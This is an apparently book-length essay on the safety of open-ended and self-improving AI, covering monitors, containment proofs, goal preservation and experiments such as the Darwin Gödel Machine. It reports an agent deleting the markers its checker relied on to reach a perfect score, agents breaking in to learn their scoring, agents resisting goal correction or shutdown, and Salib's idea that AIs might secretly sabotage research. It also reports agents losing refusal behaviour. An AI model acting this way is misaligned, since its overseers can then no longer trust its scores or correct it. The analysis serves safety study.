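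Rules can also go out of date. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a safety check covers only what people can foresee when they make it. They call a product acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows at time *t*, is no more than a limit *ε*. A system whose early products pass can later make one that fails. If a chemistry program's first thousand molecules are harmless, that is little evidence about the molecules it will propose after it moves to a different family of compounds.

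Checking each part of a system separately is also not enough. Imagine two online shops with automatic pricing. One always charges 30% more than its rival, and the other always charges 1% less. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they raise the price by nearly 29% a round, so a £10 book costs about £125 after ten rounds. Sheth and colleagues worry that harmful behaviour could emerge in the same way among agents that keep adapting to one another, even though each agent has harmless incentives.

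They also describe two incidents involving OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. In one, a user told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, an agent reportedly set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These are better examples of rules getting lost than of the dangers of creativity, since neither agent was trying to invent anything. But a system that runs for months while changing itself would have many more chances to lose a rule.

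Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to produce more honey led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. One likely reason for the difference is that the fox breeders chose which animals would reproduce in every generation, while the people who released the toads had little influence over what happened afterward.

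### Judges, limits and staged review

A person could take the fox breeder's role in an open-ended program, picking which products to develop further, but the number of products makes this difficult. FunSearch, a program that uses a language model to write and improve code, needed about a million iterations to find a better method for packing items into bins. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 70 working weeks.

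Researchers have therefore started to use language models to judge what is interesting. Models trained on large amounts of human writing can judge fairly well what people find new or worthwhile, and they don't get tired. But they make mistakes, and a search can turn a rare mistake into a common one. Suppose a million candidates include a thousand dangerous ones, and the judge catches 99.9% of those. On average, one gets through. If that candidate scores well and the program makes variations on it, the next batch may contain many more dangerous candidates that the judge can't recognise. Sheth and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them.

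The system's products may also become too hard for human judges to understand. Hughes and colleagues argue that the system would then stop being open-ended for people, since they could no longer learn from it. They want designers to build systems that explain their discoveries or aim to teach. This makes understanding part of the specification, but a system could keep running after it no longer met the definition of open-endedness.

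Another approach is to limit where the program can look. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test of this called selective discovery: find as many new ways as possible for a robot to move without ever trying one that hits a wall. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search within a small distance *ε* of behaviour already known to be safe. Such limits work best when designers know where the danger is, as they do with walls. That is harder to know in chemistry, where a small change can make a safe molecule toxic. A limit that stays fixed around the starting point also shuts out the surprises that make open-ended search useful, but if the limit moves outwards whenever something new appears safe, a hundred small steps could take the program a long way from anything people have studied carefully.

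Staged review combines the two approaches. Automatic monitors that use little computing power check everything and pass doubtful cases to monitors that use more, or to people. The program works in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and can't act outside it until someone approves. Designers can also set a complexity budget, which limits how different each product may be from the one before. Learnability helps because reviewers who keep up with an open-ended system get better at predicting its next products. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest stopping a search partway, copying it several times, and continuing each copy with different random choices. If the copies produce very different results, a forecast based on any one of them deserves little confidence.

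The main drawback of review is that the search can go no faster than its reviewers, and a company in a race may be tempted not to wait for them. Sheth and colleagues go further and say that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They don't prove this, and it can't be true of a badly designed system, where fixing a simple fault might improve safety without worsening the other two. The claim is more plausible once designers have made all the easy improvements.

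Reviewers also need tests that the search can't learn to pass. Ofria's experience suggests that such tests are hard to design. Some researchers hope to use overseers that evolve with the system, but people would then have to control the overseers too. Ecoffet and colleagues said in 2020 that they had few confident recommendations. Six years later, Sheth and colleagues still describe their own proposals as directions for research rather than complete solutions.

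### Is control provably impossible?

A stronger objection is that no method could work. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues this from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

The proof starts by assuming that a program H always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program P that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite of what H predicts. When P is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

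Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about safety in the following steps:

1. Assume that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
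4. The new program is harmful if T stops on I, and harmless if it doesn't.
5. The harm-checker could therefore tell us whether any program stops. Since nothing can do that, there is no perfect harm-checker.

To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program and has at least one way of harming people. They conclude that no procedure can contain it in every case. IMDEA Networks, the research institute of one of the co-authors, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that it "would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI".

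That goes well beyond the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues require a containment method to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A checker could instead allow only programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would sometimes block a harmless program, but it need never allow a harmful one. By the theorem, any checker that always gives an answer will make mistakes, but they could all be false alarms. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero.

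The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem rules out a single method for checking all programs, but engineers need to check only the program in front of them, and they can write it to be easy to check. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

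Alfonseca and colleagues unintentionally give a good example of a problem that can't be solved in general but can be solved in particular cases. They compare containment with the busy beaver problem, which concerns simple imaginary computers called Turing machines. One version of the problem is to find the most steps a machine with a given number of internal states can take before it stops. No general method can do this for every number of states, and when they wrote, nobody had done it for five. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case in July 2024 by proving that any such machine that starts with a blank tape and runs for more than 47,176,870 steps will never stop.

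To reach that result, the collaborators had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines would ever halt. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Turing machines deciders, part I* that they wrote programs that each recognised one kind of endless behaviour and could answer "unknown" about anything else. They never needed a method that worked for every possible machine. But the work took two years, and a five-state machine is far simpler than any modern AI system.

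Alfonseca and colleagues expect formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, to be useless against superintelligence. They say it works for restricted jobs such as scheduling trains, but a superintelligence would have the state of the whole world as its input. CSER replies that designers could build even a very capable system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. That would seriously restrict a system built to invent, since much of its work may be writing and running new programs. Its designers could require proof that each new program is safe, but they would then have to give up any invention that nobody could prove safe.

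They would also have to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume someone has already done. Modern language models are hard to check this way because developers train them rather than write them line by line. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. These practical difficulties are much better reasons for concern than the halting problem.

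In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligence, and he draws on several fields to suggest that they could never control one fully. He had already concluded in 2012 that people should never let an AI out of its "box". The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible, and full control is a very high standard. Nobody fully controls a dog or a company, but people can usually restrain the dog or shut down the company. For an inventive AI, it would be enough if people could reliably correct, stop or replace it. Yampolskiy is still right to expect its builders to provide evidence that they can, because if they are wrong about a machine more capable than any person, they might not get a second chance.

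## Would a machine choose to rewrite itself, and would its goals survive?

People could test a machine thoroughly and still know little about the version it later becomes. Unlike Turing's learning machines, a machine that can rewrite everything has no fixed rules, so its designers need some other reason to expect its goals to last.

The usual reason for expecting a machine to keep its goals is that it would judge any change by the goals it has now. Suppose a machine that runs a farm has the goal of growing as much wheat as possible, and could rewrite itself to grow barley instead. It expects to harvest 100 tonnes of wheat a year if it stays as it is and 5 tonnes if it changes, so it would keep its goal. The barley-growing version would approve of the change, but it doesn't exist yet and so doesn't make the decision. In the same way, a father would refuse a pill that made him perfectly happy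 but indifferent to his children.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved a version of this for an ideal agent with a utility function, a rule that scores every possible course of events. If the agent scores the future with its present utility function, and rewrites itself only when doing so raises the expected score, it will never choose to change the function.

### A machine that needs proof

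Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving machine around the same principle. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. The machine works as follows:

1. An ordinary program, which may not be very good, starts work on whatever task the machine has.
2. Alongside it, a proof searcher looks for a better program and a proof that it is better. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own software, its surroundings and its utility function.
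3. The machine switches to a new program as soon as it finds a proof that

   utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search

4. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine has 100 hours to run and earns 1 point an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn 1.5 points an hour but delete the proof searcher, so switching now would bring 150 points. If another 10 hours of searching would turn up a program that earns 2 points an hour, waiting would bring 10 + 90 × 2 = 190 points. In that case, as long as its axioms are true, the machine can't prove that it should switch, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because it has to beat everything the searcher might find later.

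The machine could rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful according to the old one. It therefore could not switch to a function that gave huge rewards for nothing. There are few other limits on what it could change. If it had 100 years to live, it might spend the first 10 building itself faster hardware. If its only task were to press a lever forever, it might delete most of its intelligence to press faster.

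Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Its designers would have to describe its world in formal logic, and the search for proofs could take far too long. The searcher tries programs that write proofs, giving more time to the shorter ones. Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as the best such program, apart from a constant factor. But if the best program is 100 bits long, that factor could be about 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. The machine might eventually find a way to speed up its own searcher, but it would have to use the original, slow searcher to find the first proof justifying such a change.

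Gödel also showed that if a set of axioms of this kind is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, it leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. That seems too strong, because engineers constantly adopt improvements they have tested but can't prove. The self-improving systems researchers have built also replace proof with testing.

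Even a perfect Gödel machine would prove only that a rewrite serves its own utility function. In *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". One of his sample axioms gives the machine 3 points whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The designers might intend those bits to mean that a customer is satisfied, but the machine's proofs would be about the bits. If a rewrite helped the machine seize the sensor that sends them, it could correctly prove that the rewrite would increase its utility, even if customers ended up worse off. Similarly, a Gödel machine in charge of Wiener's bottle factory could prove that a rewrite would produce more bottles.

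### Which agents tamper with their goals?

Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ideal agents that can rewrite themselves however they like. All three try to maximise

value = E[Σ *γᵏ* × *u*(*hₖ*)]

where *hₖ* is everything that has happened by step *k*, *u* is a utility function, and *γ* again makes later steps count for less. The agents differ in whether *u* is their present utility function or a future one, and in whether they realise that a rewritten agent would act differently.

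In the paper's main example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and gets a point for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its own utility function, so that every outcome counts as a win. Suppose it has ten games left, expects to win six if it keeps its goal, and will win none once it stops caring about chess. Ignoring *γ*, the agents see the choice like this:

| Agent | How it judges the change | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
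|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will play as before | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, knowing that it will play worse | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that giving itself the maximum score for everything is always an optimal choice for the hedonistic agent. They warn that agents built to maximise utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to do the same. Such an agent might then be indifferent to being switched off, or its only goal might be to stay on and keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

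An ignorant agent is more likely to damage itself by accident. For instance, a Mars rover can drive into a rock and break its computer, which changes its future behaviour. A rover that left itself out of its model of the world would have no reason to avoid that.

If a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original utility function, every version it turns itself into will also act optimally by that function. Hibbard had assumed that his agent would not make a rewrite that made no difference, but Everitt and colleagues show that the result holds however the agent chooses between equally good options. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as making itself run faster. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do. It also covers only the agent's goal, so a realistic chess agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins,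 much as Ring and Orseau's agents used the delusion box.

The theorem also applies to an agent whose utility comes from knowledge. A realistic knowledge-seeker would keep seeking knowledge through any number of rewrites, so its designers could find its curiosity impossible to remove. Curiosity that designers add to some other goal is less likely to last. Exploring usually lowers the agent's expected utility by its own estimate, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, and its designers could be unable to prevent this.

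A realistic agent would also resist correction. If its designers found they had given it the wrong goal, it would oppose the repair for the same reason that it refused to cheat at chess. An agent whose utility function was supposed to change as it learned about human values would want to keep the function it had. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem because its goal is always to do what is best for the human, and only its beliefs about what is best change.

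### Can a machine trust its successor?

The effects of a rewrite are harder to foresee when the new version is much more capable. In an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, DeepMind safety researcher Ramana Kumar said that people want an agent that can build another agent too capable for them to check in advance, so they have to trust the first agent's reasoning about safety. They could allow only safe upgrades, such as extra memory, but he thought reliably blocking even one kind of dangerous modification would take almost as much understanding as solving the whole problem.

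The machine faces the same difficulty as its designers. If it could predict every move of a better chess player, it would already be as good. It therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, for example because the successor has the same goal and reasons in the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried to describe agents that could approve similar successors for ever, like a pattern of tiles. They ran into what they called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb:

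1. A parent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
3. The parent can't predict what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have a proof from T that each of its actions is safe.
4. To approve the successor, the parent must therefore prove from T that "if T proves an action safe, it is safe".
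5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.

The parent would have to check every action itself, which defeats the purpose of building something cleverer.

Löb's theorem is surprising, because a sensible system ought to be able to trust its own proofs. Let P be the claim that the moon is made of cheese, and suppose T can prove "if T proves P, then P". Let S be the self-referential sentence "if T proves S, then P". The following reasoning can be carried out within T. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, so it proves P. By the supposition, P is then true. So if T proves S, then P. This is what S states, so T has proved S, and P follows. A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could prove anything.

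The parent could use stronger axioms than its successor, strong enough to prove that the successor's axioms are reliable. Each generation would then have weaker axioms than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve. A machine that started ten levels up would run out of levels after ten generations.

This obstacle rules out one kind of guarantee, but it doesn't imply that the successor would be unsafe, and today's AI systems don't need proofs before they act. Proof is attractive because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving a machine's goals, and the risks are independent, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. The obstacle also makes it less clear how often a Gödel machine could approve a rewrite that left important decisions to a new proof searcher. Schmidhuber argues that proving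 a rewrite useful automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to, but the machine still has to find that proof.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors. The paper sketches some first results of that kind and finds that an agent can have a reason to rewrite itself even when its goals stay the same.

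In one example from Demski and colleagues, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads has nothing to gain by paying. Before the toss, though, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so an agent that expected to refuse would want to rewrite itself into one that would pay. Demski and colleagues therefore study *updateless* agents, which do whatever they would have committed to in advance and so don't need to rewrite themselves.

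They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One condition is that the world responds to what the agent does, not to how it thinks. For example, an agent can't be penalized for being written in C++ rather than Python. In their most realistic theorem, each rewrite can change only one future response and can't trigger further rewrites. The agent must also know how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

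Demski and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions. The biggest gap is that a real machine never has time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. They have conjectures about such machines but no theorem, and they say the approach needs much more work before it yields much practical advice.

### Would a machine refuse to improve itself?

A machine that can't guarantee its successor's goals might decide not to build one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, defends this view with three claims:

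1. A stronger successor threatens its predecessor just as advanced AI threatens people.
2. AI systems will probably be able to see this danger before they can remove it.
3. If individual systems want to avoid self-improvement, they could jointly resist it.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, says that words like "fear" are metaphors here and that the argument requires only that the machines act as if they had such feelings.

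For the first claim, he imagines an AI that people have trained to make paper clips. Bending metal earned it rewards, so it learns to care about bending metal. It then trains a stronger AI with the same rewards, which discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster. This is progress by the original measure, but the first AI now has a powerful rival that uses up the metal it wants to bend. It couldn't have copied its own goal into the new system, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers that it can't interpret any better than its makers can. Exact copies might also become rivals, if each wanted to maximise the metal that it bent itself.

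The second claim depends on the order in which machines gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk, and giving a stronger system the right goals. Salib thinks they will most likely recognise the risk first, then learn to improve AI, and only later solve the problem of goals. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody knows how to guarantee its goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a while once machines reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have time to solve the problem of goals first.

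Self-improvement is most dangerous if a machine learns to pass on its goals before it learns to see the risk of rewriting itself, because it would then never have a reason to pause. Salib replies that this order is likely only if passing on goals is easy, in which case people would probably manage to pass on theirs too.

For the third claim, Salib suggests that machines could cooperate better than rival companies or countries, because there might be few of them and they might be able to read one another's code. They could also stop people from building better AI by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' programs. Salib presents this as a way AI might save humanity from itself, but machines that secretly sabotaged their makers' work would already be partly out of control.

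His argument gives good reason not to assume that any capable machine would improve itself as fast as possible. It also fits Gallow's suggestion that an agent with random desires may lean against self-improvement. There are still several reasons a machine might improve itself.

Some goals are much easier to pass on to a successor than others. "Calculate digits of π" fits into a few lines of code, and a machine can check whether its successor is doing it. Orseau's formula for information gain is also short. A machine whose goal was for knowledge to exist, whoever had it, might hand over to a better investigator, but one whose goal was to know things itself would have to be more careful. Salib's argument works best for systems like today's, whose goals come from training and are hard to read.

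Many improvements also leave a machine's goals alone. It could buy faster processors, gather better data, build a tool for one job, or run temporary copies of itself and delete them when they finished. Salib accepts that better hardware carries relatively little risk for the machine, but he argues that thinking much faster could itself change a system's priorities. He adds that the machine might need a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. The point about the factory is fair for a machine working in secret, but a machine could rent more computing power instead of building a factory.

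A machine could choose to improve itself because it fears that a rival will. Suppose two machines each get a payoff of 3 if neither improves itself and 1 if both do. If only one improves, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Both do best by holding back, but a machine that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 3*q* from holding back and 1 + *q* from improving. It should hold back only if *q* is more than a half. The machines could gain that confidence by reading each other's code, provided that they can understand it and that nobody else joins the race.

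Most importantly, the machine may not make this decision, since its developers choose how far to improve it. Salib admits that people could waste the pause he predicts by pushing AI beyond human ability themselves. He also warns that they might improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals and so would not recognize any danger in doing so. A machine that expected its developers to replace it anyway might prefer to help design its replacement, to try to pass on some of its goals.

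### What spreads

When many variants compete, the outcome also depends on which of them spread. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 AI systems refuse to copy or improve themselves, and the other one doubles its numbers every month. After ten months there are 1,024 copies of it, and they outnumber all the rest. In general, if a variant starts with a share *p* of the population and multiplies by *g* in each round while the others stay constant, its share after *n* rounds is

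*pgⁿ* / (*pgⁿ* + 1 − *p*)

No system has changed its mind, but the typical system now favours self-improvement.

Selection requires only that variants differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that some variants spread faster than others. Nobody has to want the result, just as nobody designed the parasites that evolved in the Tierra simulation. People do most of the selecting among commercial AI systems. If one model helps build its successor and another refuses, the developer will probably keep the first and retrain the second.

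Selection can also undo the goal stability that Everitt and colleagues prove for a single agent. Even if each agent protects its goals as well as it can, any copying errors that help a variant spread will become more common. A goal such as "learn whatever you can" could gradually give way to "gather whatever computing power you can" without any agent choosing the change.

Salib mentions selection only briefly, saying that it would improve AI less reliably than deliberate research and that it isn't what people usually mean by self-improvement. Both points are reasonable, but they offer little reassurance to the people the results would affect.

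Developers can use selection to their advantage by discarding variants that behave badly, as breeders did with aggressive foxes. But as with Ofria's mutants, they can remove only what their tests detect, so a variant that behaves well only during tests would survive. They would also have to control copying, because a variant that could spread without permission would no longer need to pass their tests.

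## What have experiments with self-modifying agents found?

Researchers have some evidence from building small systems that copy, change and test themselves. These systems rewrite ordinary computer programs and use tests to find out which changes help, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require a proof that a change helps before making it. The small systems have become much better at the tests, but one cheated, and others became less safe in ways their tests didn't measure.

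### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these systems, usually called DGM. DGM starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights never change. The agent can rewrite only the program around the model, including its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps.

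One cycle works like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

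In the main experiment, only about half of the child agents could still edit code. The system discarded the rest because they could not solve tasks or produce children of their own.

The system picks parents at random, but gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This gives neglected lines a chance to turn into something good.

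The changes were the kind a competent programmer might make. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. Its descendants could view a few lines at a time and replace a single passage. Later ones made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best.

### How much did it improve?

Over 80 cycles, the share of SWE-bench problems that the best agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. These are real problems from Python software projects. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

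Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search, where the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always picks the best scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

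The second row has no recursion, because the agent doing the editing never gets better at editing. The agents it edited still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, and letting improved agents do the editing added another 11. More than half of the total gain therefore came from trial and error by an unchanged editor.

The archive mattered even more. Without it, the system gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because one bad change left every later version with a worse starting point. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. Lehman and Stanley's robots similarly benefited from steps that seemed to lead away from the exit.

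Some of the improvements also worked with other models. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, transferred less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the original. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot gain of about one point could easily be noise. That agent's changes may mostly work around o3-mini's weaknesses.

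DGM could not change its model's weights, its tests, or the rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new versions to keep. Better tools and instructions could help it get much more done, but the frozen model limited how much it could improve.

### Letting the improver improve

Later systems change the way DGM picks parents or let agents edit more of the process. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, start from the observation that an agent can be good at coding and still produce poor descendants. Their system judges a potential parent by its whole family:

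family score = tasks passed by the agent and all its descendants / tasks they attempted

Suppose agent A passes 6 tasks out of 10, and its two children pass 3 each. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 6 and 8. A's family scores 12/30, or 40%, and B's scores 18/30, or 60%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, although A is the better coder.

The family score was a much better guide to an agent's long-term potential than the measures used in two earlier systems. Its correlation with later improvement was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, while the earlier measures had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. The best agent found using this score solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the earlier systems. On a related benchmark, one agent found this way matched the best officially checked agents that people had designed.

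*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making the improvement procedure editable. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites both parts. In DGM, rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. But an agent that gets better at writing poems doesn't get better at editing its own code. A hyperagent can work on its poetry and its self-editing separately.

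In one test, hyperagents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected particular papers. Their accuracy on new papers rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing human-built system. The first agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Tossing a coin would get 50%, so the rise overstates how much the predictions improved. A hand-adapted version of DGM reached 59%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents' score.

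The next experiment tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving things in general. The researchers took improvers that had evolved on paper reviews and robot training, stopped them from changing, and had them improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad maths problems. After 50 rounds, the best agents agreed with expert graders 63% of the time, while those made by the original improver scored 0%. Transferring only the improving part gave 62%, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 10%.

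This is the clearest sign of recursive self-improvement in these experiments, because skill at making improvements carried over. Some of that skill may have been simple, though. The untrained maths grader scored zero because of its answer format, so an improver that had learned to check the format would have had a large advantage.

The advantage also shrank over time. After 200 rounds of rewriting themselves, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, which was not a significant difference. *Hyperagents* notes that gains are harder to make at higher scores, but acknowledges that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

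### The agent with a perfect score

All these systems depend on their tests, and DGM showed how that can go wrong. Its language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it hadn't. For example, it would write that it had run software tests and they had all passed, when it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues asked DGM to fix this fault, which they call hallucination of tool use.

The researchers used special markers to detect false tool calls. An agent's program added the markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool, so if they appeared in text that the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding false tool calls and, if it avoided them, up to 1 more for using real tools throughout. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

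DGM ran for 150 cycles. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and partly solved the problem. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting claims about tools the model had not used.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two changes to the original code. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

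This is specification gaming, but the agent may not have meant to cheat. It could not see the checking code, and it described the change in a program comment as a switch to a "structured format", so it may have been tidying up. The change received a perfect score either way, and a high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent. Ofria's self-copying programs also got past a test without intending to.

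Agents gamed the checks more often when they could read the checking code, so hiding it helped. But this may work less well with more capable agents. OpenAI's agents also couldn't see how their test was scored, and they broke into Hugging Face to find out.

DGM could also have cheated in the main experiment. o1's input included both the failure logs and the official tests for the failed task, so o1 could have suggested building the answers into the agent. The run produced only 80 agents, so Zhang and colleagues could inspect the logs and code changes by hand. They found no sign of this cheating and no harmful or malicious behaviour.

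The developers of the hyperagents did not let the agents change the evaluator, partly to prevent gaming. They also hid the final test tasks, but they accept that an agent could still game its scores during the search. A preliminary experiment let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, and their paper suggests letting them edit the evaluation process too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that discusses hyperagents, notes that keeping the improvement process from degenerating becomes a challenge as such systems become more open-ended.

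### Getting better and less safe

A system can also pass its tests without cheating and still lose something the tests don't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" when it leads to undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in agents that changed their own model, memory, tools or workflow.

Two of the experiments measured how agents responded to requests for malicious software, before and after they had improved themselves at ordinary programming:

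| What the agent changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

**Memory.** The first agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. With those notes, it refused far fewer harmful requests than an agent without any. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience, and their remedy was to tell the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. They didn't test a third agent with equally long but irrelevant notes, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in refusals came from what the notes said rather than their length.

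In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent went through 100 rounds of conversation. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50, but it then granted an unreasonable request for a refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Shao and colleagues also wrote misleading histories for seven leading models of 2025. Several, including GPT-5, followed the histories against the interests of users or owners in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. None of the models behaved unsafely without the histories. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the 60% figure measures the models' vulnerability and doesn't estimate how often an agent would go wrong by itself.

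The second agent in the table spent 20 rounds reorganising its workflow for writing code. It arrived at a seemingly harmless method, which was to write three answers and pick the best. But the selection step tended to favour detailed answers, so when the request was for malware, it could choose a working version over a harmless imitation. The remedy was an instruction to consider safety when choosing.

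Some systems train their own weights on problems they invent. Shao and colleagues tested several of these and found that all had become less safe, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over a run of 200 training steps. After training itself, one agent that operated a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. A short course of safety training on one of the other models raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

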